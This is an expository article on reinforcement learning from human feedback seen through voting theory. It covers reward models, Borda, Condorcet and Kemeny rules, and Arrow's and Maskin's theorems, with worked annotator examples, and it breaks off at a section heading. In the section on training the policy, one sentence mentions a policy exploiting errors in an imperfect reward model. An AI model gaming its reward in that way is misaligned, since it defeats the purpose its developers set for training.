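# Voting Rules for Learning from Human Rankings and Pairwise Preferences

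## From human choices to a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences by giving each response a single score, and further training shifts the language model toward responses with high scores. Social choice theory uses mathematics to study how people with differing preferences can reach a collective decision, as in an election. It applies to RLHF when annotators disagree. The scores put all the responses in one order, and a procedure that combines many people's orders into one is a voting rule, even if its designers did not think of it that way.

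RLHF is now one of several stages in training a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on web text into three kinds, which are imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. No vote is needed when a program can check the answer. Preference training covers the rest, including style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where people's judgments are the only standard.

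### Collecting the judgments

In the terms of voting theory, the annotators are voters and the responses are candidates. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and influential example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. The team then split each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine responses became 36 comparisons and a ranking of four became six. It averaged over the pairs from each prompt, which keeps a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

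Other projects show annotators two responses at a time and ask for a graded answer, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". According to Lambert, most teams then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. So a judgment that one response is slightly clearer usually counts as much as a judgment that the other is harmful.

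The full list of all annotators' rankings is a *profile*. Suppose 19 annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Splitting these rankings into pairs gives three head-to-head counts. The last column shows the *pairwise preference probability* P(y≻z), the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z.

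| Pair | For the first | For the second | P(first ≻ second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 12 | 7 | 0.63 |
| C against A | 10 | 9 | 0.53 |
| C against B | 10 | 9 | 0.53 |

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a learned function r that gives each response one number. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single value. To connect such numbers to choices, engineers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

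$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. When the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 73% will choose the response with the higher reward, and when they differ by 2, 88%. Only the differences matter, since adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction.

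Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For a dataset of comparisons in which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻ on prompt x, that means minimising the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss when the preferred response already has a much higher reward, about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and steadily more as the rejected response's reward rises above the preferred one's. If A and B are the only responses, the 19 annotators contribute twelve terms that favour B and seven that favour A. The loss is lowest when σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 12/19, which is a reward gap of log(12/7), or about 0.54. The Plackett–Luce model generalises the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the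 best of those left, and so on. With two responses, the two models are the same.

### Training the policy

The language model in training is the *policy*, π, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The last step raises its average reward while charging it for moving away from the *reference policy* π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

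KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of distance. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

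If training reaches the exact optimum, the new policy is π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), so a small β amplifies differences in reward. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often. With the reward gap of 0.54 between B and A, the trained policy at β = 1 produces B about 1.7 times as often as A, which matches the 12 to 7 split among the annotators. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 219 to 1, and the response preferred by seven of the 19 annotators almost never appears. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in aggregation that looks minor in the rewards can become large in the policy.

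### The vocabulary of voting

A *voting rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns a collective result. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* separates rules that return a winner (social choice functions) from rules that return a full ranking (social welfare functions). A reward model is closer to the second kind, with distances between the places added. Four terms describe what a profile may contain or what a rule may guarantee:

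- A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response in a majority vote between the two. Some profiles have none.
- *Unanimity*, or Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers y to z, the result ranks y above z.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the collective order of y and z depend only on how annotators order those two. A change of mind about some third response must not flip it.
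- *Monotonicity* requires that if some annotators move y up in their rankings and change nothing else, y does not drop in the result.

Some of these requirements conflict, even though they look mild. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship can accept every possible profile, always return a complete and transitive ranking, and satisfy both unanimity and IIA. A dictatorship here is a rule under which one fixed voter's preferences always prevail. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual conclusion that IIA has to be given up, so the collective order of two responses will depend in part on which other responses are included.

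Among the 19 annotators, C is the Condorcet winner, but it beats A and B by only one vote each. A has the most first places, with seven against six each for B and C. B has the only decisive victory in the table. Each response has some claim to win, and established voting rules pick different winners.

### Why disagreement turns estimation into voting

The standard account of reward modelling assumes one true reward, which every annotator perceives with some error. It therefore treats annotators' choices as noisy measurements rather than votes, and expects more data to average out their disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the pipeline's built-in assumptions that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

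The 19 annotators' choices violate the assumption. Fitting each pair separately puts B's reward 0.54 above A's, C's 0.11 above A's, and C's 0.11 above B's. But if C is 0.11 above B and B is 0.54 above A, then C must be 0.65 above A, so no three rewards fit all three counts. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve does not help. If C has a higher reward than B, then C should beat A by at least as much as B does, but C gets 10 votes against A and B gets 12. In a sample of 19, this could be chance. If the whole population splits in these proportions, though, collecting more comparisons will not remove the mismatch.

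The fit therefore has to compromise, and any compromise favours some annotators over others. The loss function determines which compromise the fit makes. Under idealised conditions, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes more generally that loss functions act as implicit aggregation rules in auctions and ranking systems as well as in RLHF.

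How often annotators disagree is easier to measure than why they disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers, who had taken a screening test and received detailed instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these.

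That last figure could reflect a clash of values between experts and the crowd, but plain error could also produce it. If every annotator independently picked the better response four times in five, and nobody called a tie, opposite verdicts would turn up on about 11% of such items. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and plural values as well as to noise, and we can't tell from the counts alone how much each contributes. The logistic loss treats a careless mistake and a considered moral objection the same way.

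Conitzer and colleagues take up this problem in a position paper that grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They argue that RLHF assumes a ground-truth reward, so when feedback comes from people who differ, fitting the reward amounts to "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Somebody's view prevails without anyone having decided whose it should be or by what rule. Social choice theorists have spent decades working out which rules have which properties, and Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use that work to choose a rule deliberately.

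In their example, 23 voters rank three alternatives, and three standard rules each produce a different winner. The rules are the Borda count, which awards points by place; instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places; and ranked pairs, which builds a ranking from the head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest one when they conflict. The majorities conflict here because the first alternative beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

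The paper also predicts a fairer system, fewer blind spots because more people have looked, and wider public acceptance, but offers no experiments to support these predictions. Its central argument, that any single score representing people who disagree already relies on some rule for combining their preferences, does not depend on them.

### How a reward model differs from an election

Theorems about elections do not automatically carry over to learning from human preferences. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two problems. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and the theory commonly assumes that every voter ranks all of them. A language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses. Each annotator sees only a few, few annotators see any given response, and there is no guarantee about which annotators judge which responses.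 In some datasets, no two people rate the same item. Jha notes that this is true of PRISM, a collection of conversations with people's preferences attached, because it assigns one participant to each conversation. A complete profile like the one with 19 annotators is therefore an idealisation, and real data contain only scattered parts of such a profile.

The output also differs, because an election produces a winner while a reward model must score responses, including ones that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig therefore define a voting rule for this setting as a function that maps a response's features, including its prompt, to a score. They split the task into two problems, generalising to new responses and aggregating over people, and argue that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on the first.

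Familiar requirements then need restating, because a rule might respect unanimity on the responses in its training data and break it on new ones. The restated unanimity requirement is close to the original, with a margin added. Condorcet consistency (the requirement that a Condorcet winner rank first) changes more, because the new version replaces the majority vote with the average strength of preference across the population. A small group with strong feelings can outweigh a lukewarm majority in an average, but not in a head-to-head count.

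Halpern and colleagues extend the point about generalisation, arguing that the score has to carry over to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a much wider public. They add that users interact with the policy, not the reward model, and a reward model with an attractive property need not produce a policy that has it. For example, suppose the reward model scores B 0.54 higher than A, as the majority preferred, but the reference policy produces A nine times as often as B. By the formula for the optimal policy with β = 1, the trained policy still produces A about five times as often as B.

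## Positional scoring rules

A positional scoring rule gives each response a fixed number of points for its place in an annotator's ranking, then adds up the points over all annotators. For m responses, the *score vector* (s₁, s₂, …, s_m) lists what each place is worth. Points never rise from one place to the next, and first place must earn more than last. If d(y, j) is the number of annotators who put response y in place j, its total is

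$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j \, d(y, j).$$

Several well-known rules differ only in their vectors:

| Rule | Score vector | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, …, 0) | First places |
| k-approval | k ones, then zeros | Appearances in the top k |
| Veto | (1, …, 1, 0) | Rankings that do not put the response last |
| Borda count | (m−1, m−2, …, 1, 0) | Responses ranked below it |

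Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, mention another vector, which gives three points for first place, one for second and none after that. They also show that multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, never changes the result. With three responses, any vector therefore reduces to (1, s, 0), and the only remaining choice is s, the value of a second place as a fraction of a first place. It is 0 for plurality, 1/2 for Borda and 1 for veto.

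### A Condorcet winner that no score vector elects

Counting places in the 19-annotator example gives these totals:

| Response | First | Second | Third | Score with (1, s, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 10 | 7 + 2s |
| B | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 + 9s |
| C | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 + 8s |

A wins when s is below 1/7, and B wins when s is above 1/7. C never wins, although it is the Condorcet winner. C has as many first places as B but one fewer second place, so B outscores C whenever second places earn points. When they earn none, A outscores both.

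Plurality also elects the response that does worst head-to-head. A loses to B by 12 to 7 and to C by 10 to 9, so it is the *Condorcet loser*, the response that loses every pairwise contest. A wins under plurality because the twelve annotators who rank another response first split evenly between B and C.

Condorcet found a similar case in 1785. In his 81-voter example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through, candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places, so A could outscore B only if second place earned more points than first. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974) shows that for any m ≥ 3 candidates, there is a profile in which at least m−2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every scoring vector that gives fewer points to each lower place. So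 no choice of points can guarantee that a Condorcet winner is elected.

How often a positional rule fails to elect the Condorcet winner depends on the voters. One standard benchmark assumes a large number of voters who rank candidates at random. Brams and Fishburn report that with three candidates under this assumption, plurality elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, about 76% of the time, and Borda does so more often than any other positional rule. Real annotators do not rank at random, so the benchmark helps compare rules but gives little indication of how often they will fail on preference data.

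### Borda points are pairwise wins

In a ranking of m responses, the one in place j has m−j others below it, and m−j is also its number of Borda points. Adding up Borda points therefore gives the same total as adding up head-to-head votes:

- A gets 7 votes against B and 9 against C, for a total of 16.
- B gets 12 votes against A and 9 against C, for a total of 21.
- C gets 10 votes against A and 10 against B, for a total of 20.

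Dividing these totals by 38 (19 annotators times two rivals) gives the average chance of beating a random rival, which is 0.42 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.53 for C. Borda and Condorcet both use the head-to-head counts, but Condorcet considers only who won each contest, while Borda also includes the margin. B's five-vote win over A counts for more under Borda than C's two one-vote wins.

This means that Borda never ranks a Condorcet winner last. The three totals add up to 57, so the average is 19, and a Condorcet winner's total is above average because it takes more than half the votes in every contest. By the same reasoning, Borda never ranks a Condorcet loser first. John H. Smith proved in 1973 that every other positional rule puts the Condorcet winner last in some profile. The 19 annotators provide an example. If a second place is worth a tenth of a first, the Condorcet winner C comes last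 with 6.8, behind A with 7.2 and B with 6.9.

Real comparison data complicate the definition because annotators skip pairs and call ties. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the score. One counts only wins, so a response can gain simply by appearing in more comparisons. The other adds half a point whenever an annotator is indifferent between two responses or expresses no preference. The two versions agree when rankings are complete and have no ties.

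### What pairwise feedback cannot show

Suppose two annotators rank A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A. They disagree about every pair, so each head-to-head count is one to one. Another two annotators, who rank B≻A≻C and C≻A≻B, also disagree about every pair. Nobody who sees only the counts can tell the two groups apart, but positional rules treat them differently:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A | 1 | 2s | 1 |
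| B≻A≻C and C≻A≻B | 2s | 1 | 1 |

If s is above 1/2, B wins in the first group and A wins in the second. If s is below 1/2, B comes last in the first group and A comes last in the second. Only s = 1/2, the Borda value, produces a three-way tie in both groups.

The argument extends to any number of responses. In a profile that contains every possible ranking once, all responses tie under any score vector. One of these rankings has x directly above y, and another has y directly above x. Swapping x and y in both rankings leaves every pairwise count the same, because x loses a vote against y in one and gains one in the other. The scores stay the same only if the difference in points between the two places is equal in both rankings. Since the two responses could be at any adjacent places in each ranking, the difference between adjacent places must always be the same, which leaves only Borda. *Balancedness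 of Social Choice Correspondences* (Kelly and Qi, 2018) uses this kind of swap to characterise the Borda rule among scoring rules when the number of voters is fixed.

A developer who pools pairwise comparisons can therefore no longer apply any positional rule except Borda. This matters if, for example, the developer wants to avoid responses that many people consider the worst of the set. Veto, the natural rule for that purpose, would choose B in the first group and A in the second. But the pooled comparisons are identical in the two groups, and would still be identical if each group were copied a thousand times.

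Full rankings contain enough information to compute the other rules too. For example, the rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT can be used to compute plurality, veto or any other positional score within each set of responses. Splitting a person's ranking into pairs preserves this information, because the ranking can be recovered from the complete set of pairs. Training loses the information when it adds up the pairs without tracking which ones came from the same ranking.

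### Why a few simple conditions lead to points

It may seem arbitrary to consider only rules that award points by place. Smith in 1973 and H. Peyton Young in 1974 and 1975 showed that such rules follow from more basic conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with four:

- *Anonymity*: if two annotators exchange rankings, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if two responses trade places in every ranking, they trade places in the result.
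- *Reinforcement*: if two separate groups have at least one winner in common, the winners of the merged group are exactly the ones they share.
- *Continuity*: if one group elects A and another elects B, then adding enough copies of the first group to the second makes A the winner.

Young proved that scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy all four conditions. Brams and Fishburn's version of the theorem also requires monotonicity, which ensures that a higher place never earns fewer points, and excludes rules that always give the same result.

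The argument relies mainly on reinforcement. Under anonymity, only the number of annotators behind each ranking matters, so with three responses a profile is a list of six counts, or a point in six-dimensional space. Under reinforcement, if A wins in two profiles, A also wins in their sum and in any number of copies of either. The profiles where A wins therefore form a convex cone, as do the profiles where B wins, and a flat boundary separates the two cones. Algebraically, each ranking adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B or subtracts a fixed amount from it, and the sign of the total determines which response is ahead. Neutrality then makes those amounts depend on positions in the ranking instead of on particular responses.

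Continuity excludes rules that use a second scoring system to break ties in the first. Suppose one group of voters elects A over B only on the tie-break, and another group gives B a higher score than A in the first system. Under such a rule, A would lose the combined vote no matter how many copies of the first group were added.

Reinforcement is a natural requirement for preference data, which often arrive in batches. If two batches of annotators each favour the same response, merging them should not produce a different winner. But no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that uses two small districts:

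| District | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 rank A≻B≻C, 2 rank B≻C≻A, 2 rank C≻A≻B |
| 2 | 1 ranks A≻B≻C, 2 rank B≻A≻C |

The first district is symmetric, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie. In the second, B is the Condorcet winner. Since B is the only winner the districts share, reinforcement requires B to win the merged vote. But A is the Condorcet winner of the merged vote, beating both B and C by 5 to 4. Borda elects B, with 11 points to A's 10. Choosing a rule therefore means giving up either reinforcement or the guarantee that a Condorcet winner is elected.

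Young showed in 1974 that two more conditions single out Borda from the other scoring rules. *Faithfulness* requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins. *Cancellation* requires that if every pair of candidates ties head to head, all the candidates tie. Every pair ties in the two-annotator groups above, and only Borda gives the overall tie that cancellation requires. *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules* cites a list of more than forty characterisations of scoring rules.

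The mathematician Donald Saari, a defender of Borda, uses a related idea to argue that Condorcet winners should sometimes lose. When equal numbers of people hold three rankings that form a cycle, such as A≻C≻B, C≻B≻A and B≻A≻C, their opinions are symmetric, so Saari argues that they cancel out and should not affect the result. The 19 annotators contain two copies of this cycle. Removing those six people leaves 13, who prefer B to A by 8 to 5 and B to C by 7 to 6. B is now the Condorcet winner, so C held that status only because of the six people removed. Removing them does not change the gaps between the Borda totals.

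A defender of Condorcet would reply that the six do not cancel in the comparison of B with C, because four of them prefer C. Saari's argument assumes that a balanced cycle contains no useful information about any single pair, and someone who cares about pairwise majorities has no reason to accept this.

### Arrow's theorem and a weaker independence condition

Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more responses, no rule without a dictator can satisfy both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). All positional rules violate IIA, and some also violate unanimity. Plurality, k-approval and veto give the same points to some adjacent ranks, so two responses can tie even when everyone prefers the same one.

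The 19-annotator example shows how Borda fails. Suppose the two annotators who rank B≻A≻C switch to A≻B≻C. Nobody has changed their mind about B and C, but B's total falls from 21 to 19 while C's stays at 20, so C overtakes B. Removing a weak response can have an even larger effect. In one of Brams and Fishburn's examples, seven voters give a, b, c and x Borda scores of 13, 12, 11 and 6. If x drops out, the order of the other three reverses.

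Whether this is a defect depends on why we want IIA. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the main reason is to prevent spoilers, candidates who change the result by splitting another candidate's support. In the 19-annotator example, C is a spoiler under plurality, which ranks A above B by seven first places to six. If the six annotators who rank C≻B≻A moved C to last place, B would lead A by twelve to seven, even though no one had changed how they rank A relative to B.

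Maskin's *modified IIA* requires the collective order of y and z to stay the same between two profiles only if every annotator ranks y and z in the same order in both, with the same number of other responses between them. In the plurality example, A and B are next to each other before and after the change, so modified IIA forbids the reversal. In the Borda example, A moves out from between B and C, so modified IIA permits the reversal.

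Counting the responses ranked between two others is justified because it gives information about strength of preference. Suppose an annotator privately assigns a value to each of three responses, and an outside observer has no prior reason to tell the responses apart. If z falls between x and y, then x and y hold the highest and lowest of the three values, whereas they hold neighbouring values if z falls above or below both. The expected gap between x and y is therefore larger when z lies between them. Maskin shows that this is the only conclusion about strength of preference the observer can draw without knowing more about how the values are distributed.

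The assumption fits language models fairly well when the responses are independent samples from the same model, since nothing distinguishes them before anyone reads them. It fits less well when a developer compares a new model with an old one. Even where it holds, it supports a conclusion only about the average strength of preference, which can be badly wrong for a particular person.

Maskin's theorem is that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the seven conditions below. Unanimity and the absence of a dictator then follow without further assumptions. No condition is redundant, because for each one there is a rule that satisfies all the others:

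| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule returns a ranking for every profile | Majority rule, which can produce cycles |
| Modified IIA | Same order and same number of responses between y and z in every ranking, so same collective order | Instant runoff |
| Anonymity | Exchanging rankings between annotators changes nothing | Borda with extra weight for some annotators |
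| Neutrality | Renaming the responses renames the result in the same way | Borda with bonus points for one response |
| Positive responsiveness | If y rises relative to z in some rankings, y does not fall relative to z in the result, and a tie between them breaks in y's favour | A permanent tie among all responses |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups reach the same ranking without ties, its top response also comes first when they merge | A variant of Borda with shifting weights |
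| Continuity | If y ranks at least level with z in a series of profiles, it also does so in the profile they approach | Borda, altered at a single tied profile |

Ranking consistency is much weaker than reinforcement. Nearly every rule in use satisfies it, including instant runoff and Condorcet-style methods such as Copeland and Kemeny. Modified IIA is therefore the condition that separates Borda from the standard alternatives.

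A special case shows where the evenly spaced points come from. Suppose a third of the annotators hold each of the rankings x≻y≻z, y≻z≻x and z≻x≻y. If the rule put x above y, then by symmetry it would also have to put y above z and z above x, which is a cycle, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the annotators rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. By modified IIA, only those shares matter for the order of x and y. By positive responsiveness, x wins if the share ranking x above y grows and loses if it shrinks. Two annotators who rank x one place above y therefore exactly balance one who ranks y two places above x, as in the Borda count, even though none of the conditions specifies this ratio. The full proof breaks every Borda tie into symmetric pieces like this one, then uses ranking consistency and continuity to combine them.

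Ranking consistency may look too mild to matter, but Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that Borda is no longer the only option without it. Let b₁ and b₂ be the shares of voters who rank x one and two places above y, and let b₋₁ and b₋₂ be the shares who rank y one and two places above x. One of Gendler's rules, which Maskin cites, ranks x above y when

$$(6 + b_2 + b_{-1})(2b_2 - b_{-1}) + (6 + b_1 + b_{-2})(b_1 - 2b_{-2}) > 0.$$

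If the first factor in each product were always 6, this would be the ordinary Borda comparison. That factor varies between 6 and 7, so the rule differs from Borda only when the two scores are close. The rule meets all of Maskin's other conditions, which suggests that modified IIA keeps a rule close to Borda and that adding ranking consistency leaves only Borda.

Maskin's proof also assumes a continuous population of voters, in which exact ties always occur somewhere, and does not establish whether the result holds for a finite number. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, prove a finite version by replacing continuity with the assumption that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the result too much. The theorem therefore does not require an infinite pool of annotators, but it does require each annotator to rank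 every response in a fixed set. It does not protect against someone adding near-duplicates to that set.

### Does Borda favour bland responses?

The most common complaint about Borda is that it favors inoffensive responses. As Halpern and colleagues describe the objection, a response that most people find acceptable can beat a more distinctive one that some people love and others strongly dislike. A model trained this way might learn to give inoffensive answers that few people would choose.

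A five-voter profile from Brams and Fishburn shows the problem clearly. Three voters rank a≻b≻c and two rank b≻c≻a. Most of the voters put a first, but Borda gives it 6 points and gives b 7. (The three could make a win by falsely ranking b last, a weakness that has its own literature.)

The usual reply is that b is the better choice for a group that has to share one outcome, because everybody ranks b first or second, while two of the five rank a last. Maskin's argument about strength of preference also supports b. The two voters who prefer b place c between b and a, which is weak evidence that they care more about the difference than the other three do. But if the three love a and barely tolerate b, their rankings will not show it, and Borda will choose the response that does less good overall.

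The objection applies to more than Borda. In the five-voter profile, b wins under every vector (1, s, 0) with s above 1/3, and veto favours compromise even more strongly than Borda does. A developer who wanted more distinctive responses could choose a lower s, but at some risk. With the 19 annotators, A wins for any s below 1/7, even though ten of them rank it last and it loses to both alternatives head to head. People can reasonably disagree about where s should lie between these extremes, but a developer who has only pooled pairwise comparisons cannot choose s, because the data fix it at 1/2.

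## Condorcet-style methods

A Condorcet-consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Dozens of these rules exist because Condorcet's principle does not specify a winner when no response beats all the others. The rules below need only head-to-head counts, so they still work on pooled comparisons.

### The majority graph

A *majority graph* has a point for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pairwise vote. For the 19 annotators, the arrows and their margins are:

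- C → B, by 1 vote (10 to 9)
- C → A, by 1 vote (10 to 9)
- B → A, by 5 votes (12 to 7)

The *Copeland rule* ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. C wins two, B wins one and A wins none, which gives C≻B≻A. The size of each majority doesn't matter, so the Copeland scores would be the same if B had beaten A by 19 to 0.

The *Kemeny rule* compares whole rankings. It counts how many of the annotators' pairwise judgments each possible ranking agrees with, and picks the ranking with the most. The 19 annotators make 57 judgments, one each for three pairs:

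| Ranking | Judgments it agrees with |
|---|---|
| C≻B≻A | 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 |
| B≻C≻A | 9 + 12 + 10 = 31 |
| B≻A≻C | 12 + 9 + 9 = 30 |
| C≻A≻B | 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 |
| A≻C≻B | 9 + 7 + 10 = 26 |
| A≻B≻C | 7 + 9 + 9 = 25 |

Kemeny agrees with Copeland here, but only just. Borda's ranking, B≻C≻A, comes second by a single judgment. (The Kemeny ranking also has a statistical reading, as the best guess at one correct order that annotators perceive with error.)

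When the arrows contain no loop and no contest is tied, they determine exactly one ranking, and both rules return it. This property, called *pairwise majority consistency*, fixes the whole order, not just the winner. Borda lacks this property because it ranks B above C although a majority prefers C.

Nanson's rule, from 1883, uses Borda points but is Condorcet-consistent. It removes every response whose Borda total is average or below, recalculates the totals among the remaining responses, and repeats. A Condorcet winner survives each round because its total is always above average. With the 19 annotators, the rule removes A first, and C then beats B by 10 to 9.

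### Breaking a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever response wins, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative to it. The rankings are symmetric, so a rule that treats annotators and responses equally must produce a tie.

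Unequal numbers give a rule more to work with. If four annotators hold the first ranking, three the second and two the third, the majorities still form a loop, but the margins differ:

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | 5 |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | 3 |
| C over A | 5 to 4 | 1 |

Copeland still produces a three-way tie, because each response wins one contest. *Ranked pairs* goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each result unless it would complete a loop. It keeps B over C and A over B, drops C over A, and returns A≻B≻C. *Minimax* elects the response whose worst defeat is the narrowest, which is again A. Kemeny also returns A≻B≻C, which agrees with 17 of the 27 judgments. (Another way out is to randomise, as in a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats by majority on average.)

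For three candidates, Condorcet advised setting aside the weakest of the three majorities. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) show in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that many modern rules do the same. With three candidates, minimax, ranked pairs, Kemeny and four other rules always elect the same winners.

With four responses, minimax can choose a different winner from Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by five votes, and all three beat D by one vote. Minimax elects D because its worst defeat is the narrowest, even though it loses every contest. The other three methods all put D last.

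| Rule | Information it uses | Work for m responses |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Who won each contest | One pass over m(m−1)/2 contests |
| Minimax | Which margins are larger than others | One pass over the same contests |
| Ranked pairs | Which margins are larger than others | Sort the contests, then check each one for a loop |
| Kemeny | The size of every margin | Up to m! rankings to compare |

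Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every input as the number of responses grows. This hardly matters for the short lists that annotators rank. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine responses at once, and a computer can quickly check all 362,880 possible rankings of nine responses. Twenty responses have about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings, so larger problems need methods that don't check every one.

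Missing votes are a bigger practical problem. Copeland gives a contest decided by one annotator the same weight as one decided by a thousand, and it has no result for a pair that nobody compared. Under rules based on margins, a pair that many people judged can have a large margin even when opinion on it is nearly even. Dividing each margin by the number of judgments removes that bias but gives tiny samples too much influence. These problems also affect reward training, where Halpern and colleagues note that reducing each pair to its majority label before the fit induces the Copeland rule.

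### Merging groups

The earlier two-district proof that Condorcet consistency conflicts with reinforcement relied on symmetry to force a tie in the first district. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) proves that the conflict arises however a rule settles cycles, even if the rule favours particular voters or candidates.

Their construction can start from any cycle. Suppose a rule elects A from the three-annotator cycle above, perhaps on a tie-break, although C beats A there by 2 to 1. Take two copies of that cycle and add a group of seven annotators, four who rank A≻C≻B and three who rank C≻A≻B. A is the Condorcet winner among the seven, so A wins in all three groups. But among all 13 annotators, C beats A by 7 to 6 and B by 9 to 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect C. If the rule had picked B or C from the cycle, relabelling the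 responses would produce the same contradiction.

Condorcet consistency and reinforcement conflict even with fewer than thirteen voters. Using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, Brandt and colleagues found that eight voters are enough to produce the conflict with three candidates, or five if the rule must treat all voters equally and all candidates equally. With fewer voters, some Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy reinforcement, but most preference datasets include more people.

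Kemeny avoids the conflict in one sense, because it outputs a ranking. Young and Levenglick call a ranking rule *consistent* if, whenever two groups share at least one resulting ranking, the merged group returns exactly the rankings they share. Kemeny meets this condition because a ranking's agreements in the merged group are the sum of its agreements in the two groups. A ranking with the most agreements in both groups therefore has the most in total, and any ranking with fewer than that in either group has fewer in total.

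Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny is the only ranking rule that is neutral, consistent and respects majorities. Respecting majorities means that the rule never places a response directly above one that beats it head to head, and that swapping two neighbours that tie head to head gives an equally good ranking.

This is a good argument for Kemeny if the goal is a full ranking, as it is when fitting a reward model. It is weaker for a developer who only wants the best response, because two groups can agree on the winner but disagree about the rest, and consistency then does not constrain the merged result.

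### When taking part backfires

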